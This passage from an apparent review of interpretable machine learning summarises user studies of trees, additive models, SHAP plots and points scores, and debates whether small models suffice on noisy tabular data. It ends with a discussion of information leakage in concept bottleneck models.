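People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a separate line defined a named concept than when the rules spelled out the whole combination of conditions each time. A lender might simplify its rules by defining "strained borrower" once as someone with high debt and new accounts, but a first-time reader would then have to find the definition and apply it before returning to the rule. Named concepts may work better for people who use them every day, but the experiment did not test this.

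None of these changes significantly affected how often people were right. However, Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules may have slowed them down instead of making them less accurate. The analysis also covered only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mainly because the researchers excluded those who failed the practice questions. The same complications might have caused more errors among less careful or less able readers. Even the people who remained did worse when asked whether a change would matter than when asked to choose a recommendation.

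### The same decisions in a smaller tree

*Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski et al., 2026) tested whether the form of a visible model matters when its decisions stay the same. At a simulated checkpoint, 186 people, nearly all without military experience, had to classify each approaching vehicle as civilian or hostile by following a model they had just learned.

One group learned a small tree with three tests:

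- More than one person in the vehicle: civilian.
- Otherwise, if it does not slow down: hostile.
- Otherwise, if there is another warning, such as an intelligence report: hostile. If not: civilian.

A second group learned a complete tree, which has eight leaves because every path includes all three questions. A third group learned a table listing the same eight combinations of answers. All three models classify every vehicle identically.

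People applied the small tree wrongly about 10% of the time, compared with about 13% for each of the other formats, though these differences were statistically small. They also learned the small tree a little faster. In a surprise test at the end, people who had learned the small tree remembered 98% of its classifications on average, compared with 91% for the complete tree and 82% for the table. The small tree could be reproduced perfectly by 94% of the people who had learned it, and the table by fewer than half.

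The complete tree contains redundant conditions like those Izza and colleagues counted. When a vehicle carries two people, the first test determines the answer, but the path continues through two more tests. The checkpoint experiment suggests that such conditions trouble readers even in a tree with only three features, although the two trees also differ in overall size.

Keller and colleagues scored participants on whether they applied the model as instructed, so overruling it for a good reason would have counted as an error. The experiment did not test whether people would notice a mistake in the model.

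## Do data scientists, doctors and engineers read these models better?

Most of the experiments described so far tested lay people. Professionals do better in some ways. Doctors answered most questions about an additive model's curves correctly, and teams of experts have found dangerous patterns in models they could inspect. But data scientists working alone missed most of the faults that researchers had planted in a dataset, and some trusted a model more because they could see plots of it.

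### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company to learn what usually goes wrong with real data. They then built the same problems into a test in which a model uses American census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the people above that income to 38, the average in the data. Real datasets contain such errors because data scientists often fill in missing values with an average. The change made the model's predictions jump at exactly 38.

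Eleven data scientists explored the data and a trained model. Six had an additive model with its curves, and five had a black box of boosted trees with post-hoc plots from SHAP. All of them had a printed tutorial. The researchers asked about each problem in turn and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion:

| Problem | People who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Ages filled in with the average | 4 |
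| Three different names for federal employees | 1 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data applied to the present | 10 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Most people noticed the last two problems, which did not require spotting anything odd in a plot. At most four noticed any of the other problems. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

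One person using the additive model saw the spike and accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The same person said of the tool, "It's very transparent, and that makes me trust it more." The curve showed the fault, as its designers intended, but the person took the spike as a fact about income.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same models and plots. About half saw the additive model and the rest saw SHAP. Within each group, about half saw plots on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

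People using the additive model answered more questions about the plots correctly than people using SHAP, such as which feature was the third most important, and reported less mental effort. When the names were wrong, they also had less confidence in the model than the SHAP users. This is controlled evidence in favour of additive models, although the two tools also draw their plots differently, which could explain part of the difference.

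Few participants could say what the plots showed. Each plot had an axis labelled "Score" or "Shap value". For an additive model, this axis shows how much a feature adds to the score, in log-odds. On the plots of single features, 1.9% of participants described the axis accurately and another 7.5% were partly right. 43% just repeated the label, and 48% did not understand it, often thinking that it showed the model's prediction. The percentages combine both tools, so they don't show whether people with the additive model did better on this question.

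About two thirds of the participants rated the model more ready than not for real use, and the wrong feature names did not significantly change these ratings. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to use the model. This analysis was exploratory, and there were exceptions to the pattern. One person with two months of experience worried about the spike in age, while another with four years of experience saw no warning signs.

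### When plots make the work too easy

The 2020 study compared two kinds of plot but had no group without plots. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added one. They gave 119 practitioners the census data, with the false ages and the duplicated education feature, and asked five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. One question asked which age range was most likely to have a high income. The control group had boosted trees with no ready-made plots, and the other groups had one of four interpretability tools:

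| Set-up | People | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no ready-made plots | 25 | 59% | 19.7 minutes |
| Additive model with plots | 24 | 44% | 3.9 minutes |
| Boosted trees with SHAP plots | 25 | 42% | 4.6 minutes |
| Additive model with an interactive dashboard | 22 | 41% | 3.3 minutes |
| Boosted trees with SHAP in an interactive tool | 23 | 42% | 4.6 minutes |

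These scores are even worse than they look, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have averaged 40%. The people with additive-model plots rarely chose the option that was simply wrong, so they were not guessing at random. But 55 of their 120 answers were plausible mistakes, which matched either the most eye-catching part of a plot or a common belief about who earns more.

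Kaur and colleagues explain the result by bounded rationality, the theory that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. People can quickly get such an answer from a clear plot. The control group had to read documentation and write code, so they looked at the data for longer. The interactive tools were meant to encourage similar effort, but people found them tiring and were no more accurate with them.

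Information overload may have hampered lay users in the apartment experiments, but here the plots seem to have been too easy to read. Both explanations could be true of different people and tasks, but they suggest opposite remedies. A designer worried about overload would remove information, while one worried about hasty reading might ask users to do more of the analysis themselves.

The experiment does not show that boosted trees are easier to understand than an additive model. The control group had hints that led them to explanations, including code for ranking the features, so they also used post-hoc methods but had to assemble the explanations themselves. They took about four to six times as long as the other groups, and the extra time alone might account for their higher scores. All participants received the same $25 gift card however well they did, so they had little reason to spend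 long on a question that seemed easy. The same people might work more carefully for a company that needed the right answer.

Experience made people slightly less likely to choose the answer that merely looked right on a plot, but they still settled for plausible answers in general. The people who scored best tended to be less confident in their answers and more suspicious of the data.

A smaller study by Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), *From Curiosity to Caution*, also found no advantage for experts. Twelve expert and eleven novice data scientists used SHAP plots to examine a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The novices then got 81% of ten questions right and the experts 74%. With only 23 people, the difference could easily be chance, and the experts were all 30 or younger. Naqvi and colleagues also saw that novices went through the plots thoroughly, while experts skimmed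 them for information relevant to their own hypotheses. The study did not include an inherently interpretable model, but experts might skim the curves of an additive model in the same way.

### Doctors checking a model of deaths in intensive care

The data scientists knew about models but little about the subject. In the 2020 study, the eleven who explored the census data rated their familiarity with it at 2 out of 7. Doctors who read a medical model know the subject but little about models.

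In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested 12 doctors at a German university hospital. The model used measurements from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. It had 34 curves and 34 heatmaps. After a ten-minute video, each doctor examined four curves and four heatmaps on a computer. The researchers had chosen half of these plots for conflicting with medical knowledge.

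The doctors first read values from each plot, such as the risk at a given breathing rate, and got 91% of these right. They then judged whether statements about the plot's shape were true, for example that a rate of 35 breaths per minute carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. They got 83% of these right, though guessing would give 50%. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about two thirds of the answers. Specialists did best, with 89%, and doctors still training as specialists did worst, with 78%.

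The doctors did about as well with heatmaps as with curves, but the people in the online study of bicycle rentals did badly with heatmaps. This difference may be due more to the questions than to the readers. Each question for the doctors concerned one plot, whereas the people in the bicycle study had to work out how a prediction would change when one curve and several heatmaps changed together.

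Finally, the doctors said whether they would keep each plot in the model. Their agreement with one another was 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. If they had all kept the four plots that fitted medical knowledge and rejected the four that didn't, they would have scored 1. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept only plots that matched what they knew, while others kept most of the plots and planned to treat the model's output with caution.

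This disagreement matters because defenders of additive models expect experts to remove bad curves before anyone uses the model. If a hospital had relied on just one of these doctors, the final model would have depended heavily on which one. A hospital could instead set a standard in advance, or have several doctors discuss each plot.

The test was also easier than checking a whole model. The doctors saw only eight of the 68 plots, and the researchers had left out plots based on meaningless features, such as how much a patient's height varied over two days. They had already cut the data from 714 features to 34 to make the model manageable. Using all 714 raised the AUC from 0.850 to 0.872, but gave the model about 254,500 possible heatmaps. Unlike dermatologists who have used a concept bottleneck, these doctors were not making decisions about patients, so the study cannot show whether reading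 the plots would have improved care.

### Asthma, chest pain and a power grid

The best-known success of interpretable models began in the mid-1990s, with a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules from the same kind of data produced the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

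The project's doctors, who consider asthma a serious risk for pneumonia patients, told the researchers that the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that learned the pattern could have recommended sending asthmatics home instead of to intensive care.

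The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with 46 curves and 10 heatmaps on data from the same project. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.846. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Researchers on the earlier project had not recognised the last two patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk by Caruana (2017), added heart disease to the list. The likely explanation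 is again that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care.

The researchers also noticed an odd curve for heart rate. They checked the data and found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero. The error resembles the false ages in the census data, which most of the eleven data scientists missed.

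An expert can repair the additive model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But the expert can't tell from the data how far to raise it, because most of the asthmatics in the data received intensive treatment. Whether the original term is a fault depends on the model's purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer predicting how many patients will survive should keep it, since asthmatics who get their usual care do survive more often. A reader must therefore know how people will use the model as well as how to read the term.

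Rudin gives a similar account of engineers who worked on a power grid. When she and her colleagues showed them simple models, the engineers saw what was wrong and corrected both the data and the models. An engineer who sees only a black box's predictions can say that one looks wrong but will find it much harder to say why. Rudin argues that such corrections can make the next model more accurate, which would help explain why she finds so little difference in accuracy between readable models and black boxes.

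Both accounts are case reports by people who favour interpretable models. Neither included a control group, such as a second team searching for the same faults with a black box and post-hoc plots, and nobody knows how many faults the experts missed. The researchers who trained the additive model already knew about the asthma pattern, although the patterns for chest pain and lung disease were new to them. They did not test whether the repaired model would have led to better decisions about patients.

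Even so, the reports show that experts can find dangerous patterns by reading a model, and the experiments with data scientists do not contradict this. Caruana himself helped run the 2020 study. In the pneumonia project, modellers and doctors worked together to look for reasons not to trust a model that could harm patients. The data scientists each worked alone, on unfamiliar data, with nothing at stake. Any of these differences could explain why one group questioned a strange curve and many in the other accepted it.

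Expert reading also has limits when a model is large. Caruana and colleagues trained a second additive model on nearly 4,000 features to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. In the paper, they showed only the six terms that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients. This explains those predictions well, but a pattern like the one for asthma could easily go unnoticed in the thousands of other terms.

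### A published points score in court

American judges see a points score called the Public Safety Assessment when they decide whether to release an arrested person before trial. Its makers publish the scoring method, which uses nine factors covering age and criminal history but not race or gender. The assessment gives two ratings from 1 to 6, one for how likely the person is to miss a court date and one for how likely they are to commit a new crime, and it flags a risk of violence. Separate rules turn these ratings into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

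Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested the score in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge a printout with the score, the recommendation, and the person's age and criminal history only if the case number was even. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers.

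In the first results, which covered 1,891 cases, the printout made almost no difference overall. The judge released 705 of the 948 people with a printout on a signed promise to return, and 705 of the 943 without one. The rest had to pay a cash bond. About 30% of the people with a printout later missed a court date, compared with 29% of those without one. The printout may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but the evidence for this is preliminary and comes from smaller groups.

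The trial measured how the score affected the judge's decisions, not whether the judge understood it. A judge might have ignored the score because it was confusing, or understood it and found it added nothing to the rest of the file. The trial also compared decisions made with the score to decisions made without it. To find out whether openness itself matters, researchers would have to compare the published score with an equally accurate secret one.

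Some evidence suggests that following the score more closely would not have helped. Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score and found that its recommendations did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate. A judge who departs from a pretrial score may have good reasons, such as facts in the police account that the score leaves out. *Triage Score* (2026), which draws on another randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in Utah, uses generative AI to factor in the information in such accounts.

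Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also found that researchers still know little about how judges respond to the tools' advice, or why their responses differ.

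## Does keeping the model small solve the problem?

Many of the difficulties described so far arise because the models are large, such as trees with thousands of leaves or additive models with dozens of curves. Defenders of interpretable models can reply that nobody needs models that large. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that on most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes, models small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper predict about as well as complicated black boxes. If she is right, Bank A could replace its 1,024-leaf tree with one that its customers could read.

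An outcome is noisy if the features do not fully determine it. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently because one loses a job. Whether a photograph shows a chair, by contrast, depends only on the photograph. Rudin thinks neural networks have transformed image recognition and similar problems but have made no difference where outcomes are noisy. When she worked on predicting manhole fires in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression.

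### From noise to a simple model

The Rashomon set contains every model whose error on the training data is within some margin of the best model's. If the best model is wrong in 30% of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 31%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models under consideration that belong to this set.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noise leads to simple models as follows:

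1. Noise makes a model's measured error less reliable.
2. A complex model therefore fits more of the accidents in its training data and does worse on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this when testing on data held back from training, and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best one.
5. Because so many models are good, some of them are probably simpler still.

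To illustrate the first step, suppose one model is wrong for 5% of applicants and another for 10%. If chance then reverses a share *ρ* of all outcomes, an error rate of *e* becomes *e + ρ(1 − 2e)*. With *ρ* at 30%, the two error rates become 32% and 34%, so the gap shrinks from five points to two. Meanwhile, the typical sampling error in each rate, measured on 1,000 cases, grows from less than one point to about 1.5, so an analyst could easily pick the worse model.

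The fourth step is less obvious. Allowing one more level of tests in a tree adds many possible trees, most of them bad. On 14 datasets, Semenova and colleagues found that the Rashomon ratio, the share of possible trees that are good, fell as they raised the depth from one to seven. When they reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees of depth four rose on average.

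### What the theorems assume

In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin says that the results hold under very general conditions, but the proofs apply more narrowly.

The proof of the first step counts each prediction as right or wrong, and its basic version assumes that random noise flips each outcome independently. The proof of the fourth step for trees requires yes/no features and paths of equal length. Every leaf of every good tree must also get clearly more cases right than wrong, and there must be enough features that cannot produce a good tree by themselves. Semenova and colleagues think the last two conditions usually hold. They also concede that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

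The final step of the argument relies on a theorem from *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019). The theorem's main assumptions are that a small change to a model changes its error only a little, that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that the Rashomon set is large. Under these assumptions, the set must contain several simple models. The intuition is that if 1% of 100,000 models are good, a random draw of 526 will almost certainly include a good one. However, simple models are not a random draw, and the paper acknowledges that most of the theorem's conditions are hard to verify in practice.

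The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that a simple model lies close to every good one. Default might depend a little on each of twenty features. A four-leaf tree can test at most three of them, so it may be far from every good model, however noisy the outcomes are. If it is, the theorem doesn't apply.

The amount of data matters too. The 2023 paper gives a bound on how much worse a model can do on new cases than in training. The bound's main term is proportional to *√(σ²/n)*, where *σ²* is the variance, which rises with noise, and *n* is the number of training cases. Quadrupling the number of cases halves this term. A lender with millions of records can therefore support a more complex model than one with thousands, even if their borrowers are equally unpredictable.

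### Finding the small model

An ordinary training program may miss a good small model even when one exists. CART, the standard program for decision trees, chooses one test at a time and never revises the earlier ones. If an outcome depends only on whether two yes/no features agree, each feature looks useless on its own, so CART may never test either. Rudin argues that decision trees have a reputation for mediocre accuracy because people judge them all by CART.

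Newer programs look for the tree with the lowest total of training error and size penalty. They save time in two ways, which *Branches* (2024) credits with breakthroughs in speed:

- **Dynamic programming.** The best way to subdivide applicants with high debt and new accounts is the same whichever of those two tests came first. The program solves that problem once and stores the answer.
- **Branch and bound.** Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per leaf and the program has found a four-leaf tree with 21% error, for a total of 0.25. Any tree with 25 or more leaves has a penalty of at least 0.25 before it makes a single mistake, so the program can skip them all.

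A program that finishes such a search has proved that no tree scores better. In *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), a 16-leaf tree classified 90.9% of tic-tac-toe games correctly, while trees of the same size from two other search programs reached 86.9% and 82.4%. The least accurate tree wasted leaves by repeating earlier tests. Rudin says such searches now take seconds or minutes, even on large datasets. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds them up with guesses from a black-box model made of boosted trees.

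A scoring system, like the points table for the loan, is a linear model with a few whole-number weights. Rounding an ordinary model's weights can ruin it. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.6 become 0, 0 and 2, which removes two of the three features. A program can instead search only whole-number weights, with a penalty for each feature the model uses, and rule out entire ranges of weights as it does with trees.

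*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and finds that those designed to produce sparse models take significantly longer to train. Izza and colleagues found that even the best tree for its size can have redundant paths.

### Accuracy on benchmarks

*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) tested the belief that black boxes predict better than interpretable models. It compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

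In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more features, although this advantage narrowed over time. The advantage on larger datasets is what we would expect from the noise argument, since more data can support more complexity.

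Medical data provides a strong case for Rudin's view. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an explainable boosting machine, the popular additive model, with black boxes that include tabular foundation models. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can predict outcomes in a new one. On one set of features, the additive model scored 0.8430 and the best foundation model scored 0.8440. The additive model assessed 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the foundation model took more than 19 minutes.

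Across more varied data, black boxes do better. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess in which a lead of 240 points means winning about 80% of contests. Here each contest is a comparison of two methods on one dataset:

| Training | Additive model | LightGBM (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 1,202 | 1,206 |
| Tuned | 1,236 | 1,450 |
| Tuned, with several models combined | 1,292 | 1,532 |

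The additive model and LightGBM, the black box, perform about equally well before tuning, but LightGBM does better after it. Elo counts wins regardless of their size, so the benchmark also reports how far each method is from the best. On average, the best method on each dataset had 14.4% less error than the strongest version of the additive model and 8.3% less than the strongest version of LightGBM.

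Black boxes have since improved. Across the 51 datasets in *TabAbax* (2026), the best method for each dataset had 17% less error on average than LightGBM, tuned and combined in the same way, but only 4% less than a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular. Rudin's statement that neural networks have made no difference to noisy problems may still hold for cardiovascular risk, but it is not a safe rule for tabular data in general. A possible explanation is that foundation models improve most on datasets with less noisy outcomes, but these rankings do not separate datasets by noise.

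These comparisons also don't show that a small model performs well enough. An explainable boosting machine normally has a curve for every feature and several heatmaps, so it can perform as well as a black box and still be too large to take in. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* includes smaller models but no black boxes. For yes-or-no outcomes, the explainable boosting machine did slightly better than the other methods, most of which, including sparse trees and logistic regression, were hard to tell apart. For numerical outcomes, single trees and linear models did clearly worse than the explainable boosting machine. A method that searches for short formulas was competitive, but it did relatively worse on larger datasets, probably because it kept its formulas too short.

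### Household income from survey answers

The American social survey that Liu and colleagues used is a hard case for the reply. The data are tabular and income is surely noisy, yet the four-leaf tree explained only 28% of its variation, against 55% for the ensemble of 500 trees. Out of 15,000 available features, the tree relied on ones such as the education of a respondent's spouse and the social class that respondents assigned themselves.

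Rudin could object that an ordinary training program built this tree one test at a time, so a better four-leaf tree may exist. She also claims only that most noisy problems need little more complexity than a linear model, not that four leaves are always enough. The ten rules that Liu and colleagues extracted from the ensemble explained 50%, which supports her view. In another of their examples, on wind data, accuracy rose sharply up to 16 rules and very little after that.

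Ten rules still fit on a page, but they are harder to use than a four-leaf tree. A respondent follows only one path through the tree, whereas several rules may apply to the same person, and their weights must be added up to get the prediction. The survey shows that a small model can be nearly as accurate as a black box, but the smallest, most readable model can be far less accurate.

### When several small models are equally good

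Even where a small model is no less accurate, seeing its workings may not help people catch its errors, as in the experiments with the two-feature apartment model. The noise argument also creates a difficulty. It supports the existence of a simple model by showing that there are many good models, and the reasons for a prediction may differ between them. In Scallan's interview, Rudin herself points out that a feature can be important in one good model and unimportant in another. Chang and colleagues, for example, found that race played different roles in the two additive models of Florida defendants.

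Good models may also make different decisions about the same people. Semenova and colleagues (2023) measure this by the average share of cases on which two good models disagree, counting models with identical predictions only once. If the best model has error *L* and the margin is *θ*, that share can be no higher than

*2(L + θ)(1 − L − θ) + 2θ*

With a margin of one percentage point, the limit on disagreement is about 13% when the best model is wrong in 5% of cases and about 45% when it is wrong in 30%. Actual disagreement may be much lower, but it tended to rise on most datasets when the researchers added noise. So the conditions that make a simple model likely can also make an applicant's result depend more on which model the lender happened to choose.

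Rudin proposes examining the whole set. Programs can now list every good sparse tree for a dataset, which shows whether a feature matters in all, some or none of them. Experts can then choose a model that also meets other requirements, such as fairness. The full list is far more informative than a single tree, but it gives the analyst many small models to understand instead of one. Experts may also choose different models, just as the doctors differed on which plots to keep.

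### Fitting the model to the user

If many additive models are equally accurate, each user could have the one they find clearest. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel et al., 2025) tested this idea with 108 people who had management experience. They played managers of a bicycle-rental company and used models that predicted demand from up to five features.

The researchers prepared 92 additive models that each explained at least 83% of the variation in rentals. The models differed in which features they left out, how many pairwise terms they had, how finely their curves could bend, and whether some curves could only rise or only fall. Participants rated how helpful several models were. An algorithm then used the ratings to choose a model for each of 53 people, while the other 55 received one at random. Everyone wrote five insights for the company based on their final model.

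The algorithm chose 44 different models for the 53 people. Choosing at random from 92 models would have produced about 40, so this variety is weak evidence that people have distinct needs, although Rosenberger and colleagues cite it as evidence. The ratings are better evidence. For example, some people consistently liked models that forced the curves for temperature and wind speed to run in one direction, while others consistently disliked them.

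Personalisation did not improve the insights. On a scale from 0 to 6, insights averaged 1.82 for people with a personalised model and 1.88 for people with a random one (p = 0.66). The groups also did not differ significantly in how helpful, useful, easy or tiring they found their models. Both groups rated usefulness at about 6 out of 7, although most of the insights only described the plots.

Perhaps the choice of model hardly mattered because, with only five features, every model was easy to understand. The scores also measured how specific, relevant to the business and analytically complex the insights were, but not whether they were correct. A manager whose model left out wind speed could have concluded that wind does not affect rentals, while a colleague with an equally accurate model saw a curve showing that it does.

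## Do the concepts in a concept bottleneck carry only what their names say?

Small trees and points scores need meaningful features, which photographs lack. Concept bottleneck models supply them. The network *g*, the concept encoder, scores named concepts, and *f*, the label predictor, receives only those scores. But even someone who understands *f* perfectly will be misled if the score for "wing colour" also carries information about something else. Researchers call this extra information leakage. They have found it repeatedly since 2021 but disagree about how much it matters.

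### Three ways to train the two parts

To train such a model, researchers need examples that come with both the true concepts and the right answer, called the label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- In independent training, *g* learns to predict the concepts from the inputs, while *f* learns to predict the label from the true concepts. Researchers join the two parts only afterwards.
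- In sequential training, *g* learns in the same way, but *f* then learns from *g*'s scores instead of the true concepts.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once, and the training program minimises *error on the label + λ × error on the concepts*.

The number λ sets how much errors in the concepts count towards the total error. If λ is zero, the concept names have no influence and the model is an ordinary black box. If λ is small, training can reduce the total error by adjusting a concept score to help *f* predict the label, even if the score then matches its concept less well. Independent training prevents this because *g* never receives any information about the labels.

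Koh and colleagues found that all three kinds of model were about as accurate as ordinary networks. This was encouraging, but it raised the question of how a network could reduce an entire x-ray to ten numbers and lose almost no accuracy.

### What the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 can hide

The toy concept bottleneck for loans weights its three scores by 2, 1 and 2 and predicts default at a total of 2 or above. Suppose it scores two new applicants as follows:

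| Applicant | Irregular income | Frequent overdrafts | Heavy debt | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | repays |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 | defaults |

A loan officer who reads any score above 0.5 as "present" will think the two applicants have the same concepts. The difference between 0.6 and 0.9 may only mean that the second applicant's income is more irregular, or that the evidence for it is clearer. But suppose both incomes are equally irregular, and *g* gives the second applicant a higher score because the bank statements show payments to a betting company. The score labelled "irregular income" then also carries information about gambling. By the usual measure, *g* has still predicted the concept correctly for both people.

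Leakage can also spoil an intervention. Suppose the first applicant would repay. The officer checks this person's payslips, confirms that the income is irregular, and sets the score to 1. The total rises to 2.6, and the model predicts default. The officer has supplied a true fact but made the prediction wrong, because the score of 0.6 also reflected the absence of betting payments.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, produced the effect with simple artificial data. The data had two yes/no concepts, and the label was yes if either was present. They compared three models. One "hard" model used independent training and rounded each concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it to *f*. Two "soft" models used joint training, one with λ at 1 and the other with λ at 0.01, and passed on the unrounded scores.

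They then plotted each model's scores for the first concept. Apart from a cluster of uncertain cases near 0.5, the hard model's scores closely followed the true concept. With λ at 1, the scores also varied with the second concept and the label. With λ at 0.01, their distribution looked more like the label's than the concept's.

Take a case in which the first concept is absent and the second is present, so the label is yes. If *g* gives the first concept a score of 0.4 in such cases and 0.05 when both concepts are absent, a reader will see "absent" both times. But *f* can work out the label from that one score. (The numbers are invented.)

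With a cutoff of 0.5, the hard model and the soft model with λ at 1 predicted the concepts almost equally well, so concept accuracy did not reveal the leakage. Parisini and colleagues exposed it by intervening on the concepts. As they replaced the scores with true values, the hard model became steadily more accurate, while the models with more leakage did worse.

### One concept that did the work of ten

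The first clear evidence came from knee x-rays. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, took the arthritis task that Koh and colleagues had used, with its ten clinical concepts, and trained models that had only one concept each. One concept alone should not be enough to grade a knee well. As a benchmark, they gave *f* the true value of the same concept. The typical errors in the grade included these:

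| Model | Concept 1 only | Concept 10 only | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

For each of the ten concepts, the jointly trained model predicted the grade better from its own score than *f* did from the true concept, with errors of 0.44 to 0.50 compared with 0.59 to 0.80. It also did nearly as well with one score as with all ten. A single score must therefore have contained far more information about the grade than the concept it was named after. The sequential and independent models' results were much closer to those of *f* with the true concepts, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that only independent training may deliver the intended benefits of concept bottlenecks.

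Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, to see which parts of a photograph the bird model uses to predict each concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, even in models trained independently. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, saliency maps are post-hoc explanations and may themselves be wrong. But the result is plausible, because every training photograph of a species has the same concept labels. A network could therefore recognise the species from the whole bird and infer its leg colour without using the pixels that show the legs.

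Sequential training can produce leakage too, although *g* is trained without the labels. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) credits this finding to Mahinpei and colleagues, who concluded in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that soft concept scores carry unwanted additional information. This can happen because a soft score reflects the network's certainty, which can depend on features that also predict the label. For example, *g* might give scores near 0.6 to people whose bank statements have few entries. If these are mostly new customers, and new customers default more often, *f* can learn to associate scores near 0.6 with default. The 2022 paper illustrates the extreme case, in which concepts that are uninformative about the label still lead to high accuracy.

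Rounding the scores is an obvious remedy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) reports that Havasi and colleagues proposed models in 2022 that predict the label from concepts rounded to yes or no. Havasi and colleagues also linked leakage to concepts that do not fully determine the label, as is usual in practice.

Researchers disagree about whether rounding removes leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues hold that hard models cannot leak. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that Mahinpei and colleagues found that hard concepts still leak, though less. The two claims may be about different models, since Parisini and colleagues call a model hard only if *f* has learned from the true concepts. If *f* learns from rounded predictions, it can still exploit a pattern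 in *g*'s mistakes, such as a tendency to mark gamblers with regular incomes as having irregular ones.

### Measuring leakage

The single-concept test shows that a model leaks, but it requires training new models and does not show how much each concept leaks in the original one. Parisini and colleagues define leakage using mutual information, written *I(A; B)*, which is the amount by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. If *c* is a true concept, *ĉ* is its predicted score and *y* is the label, there are two kinds of leakage:

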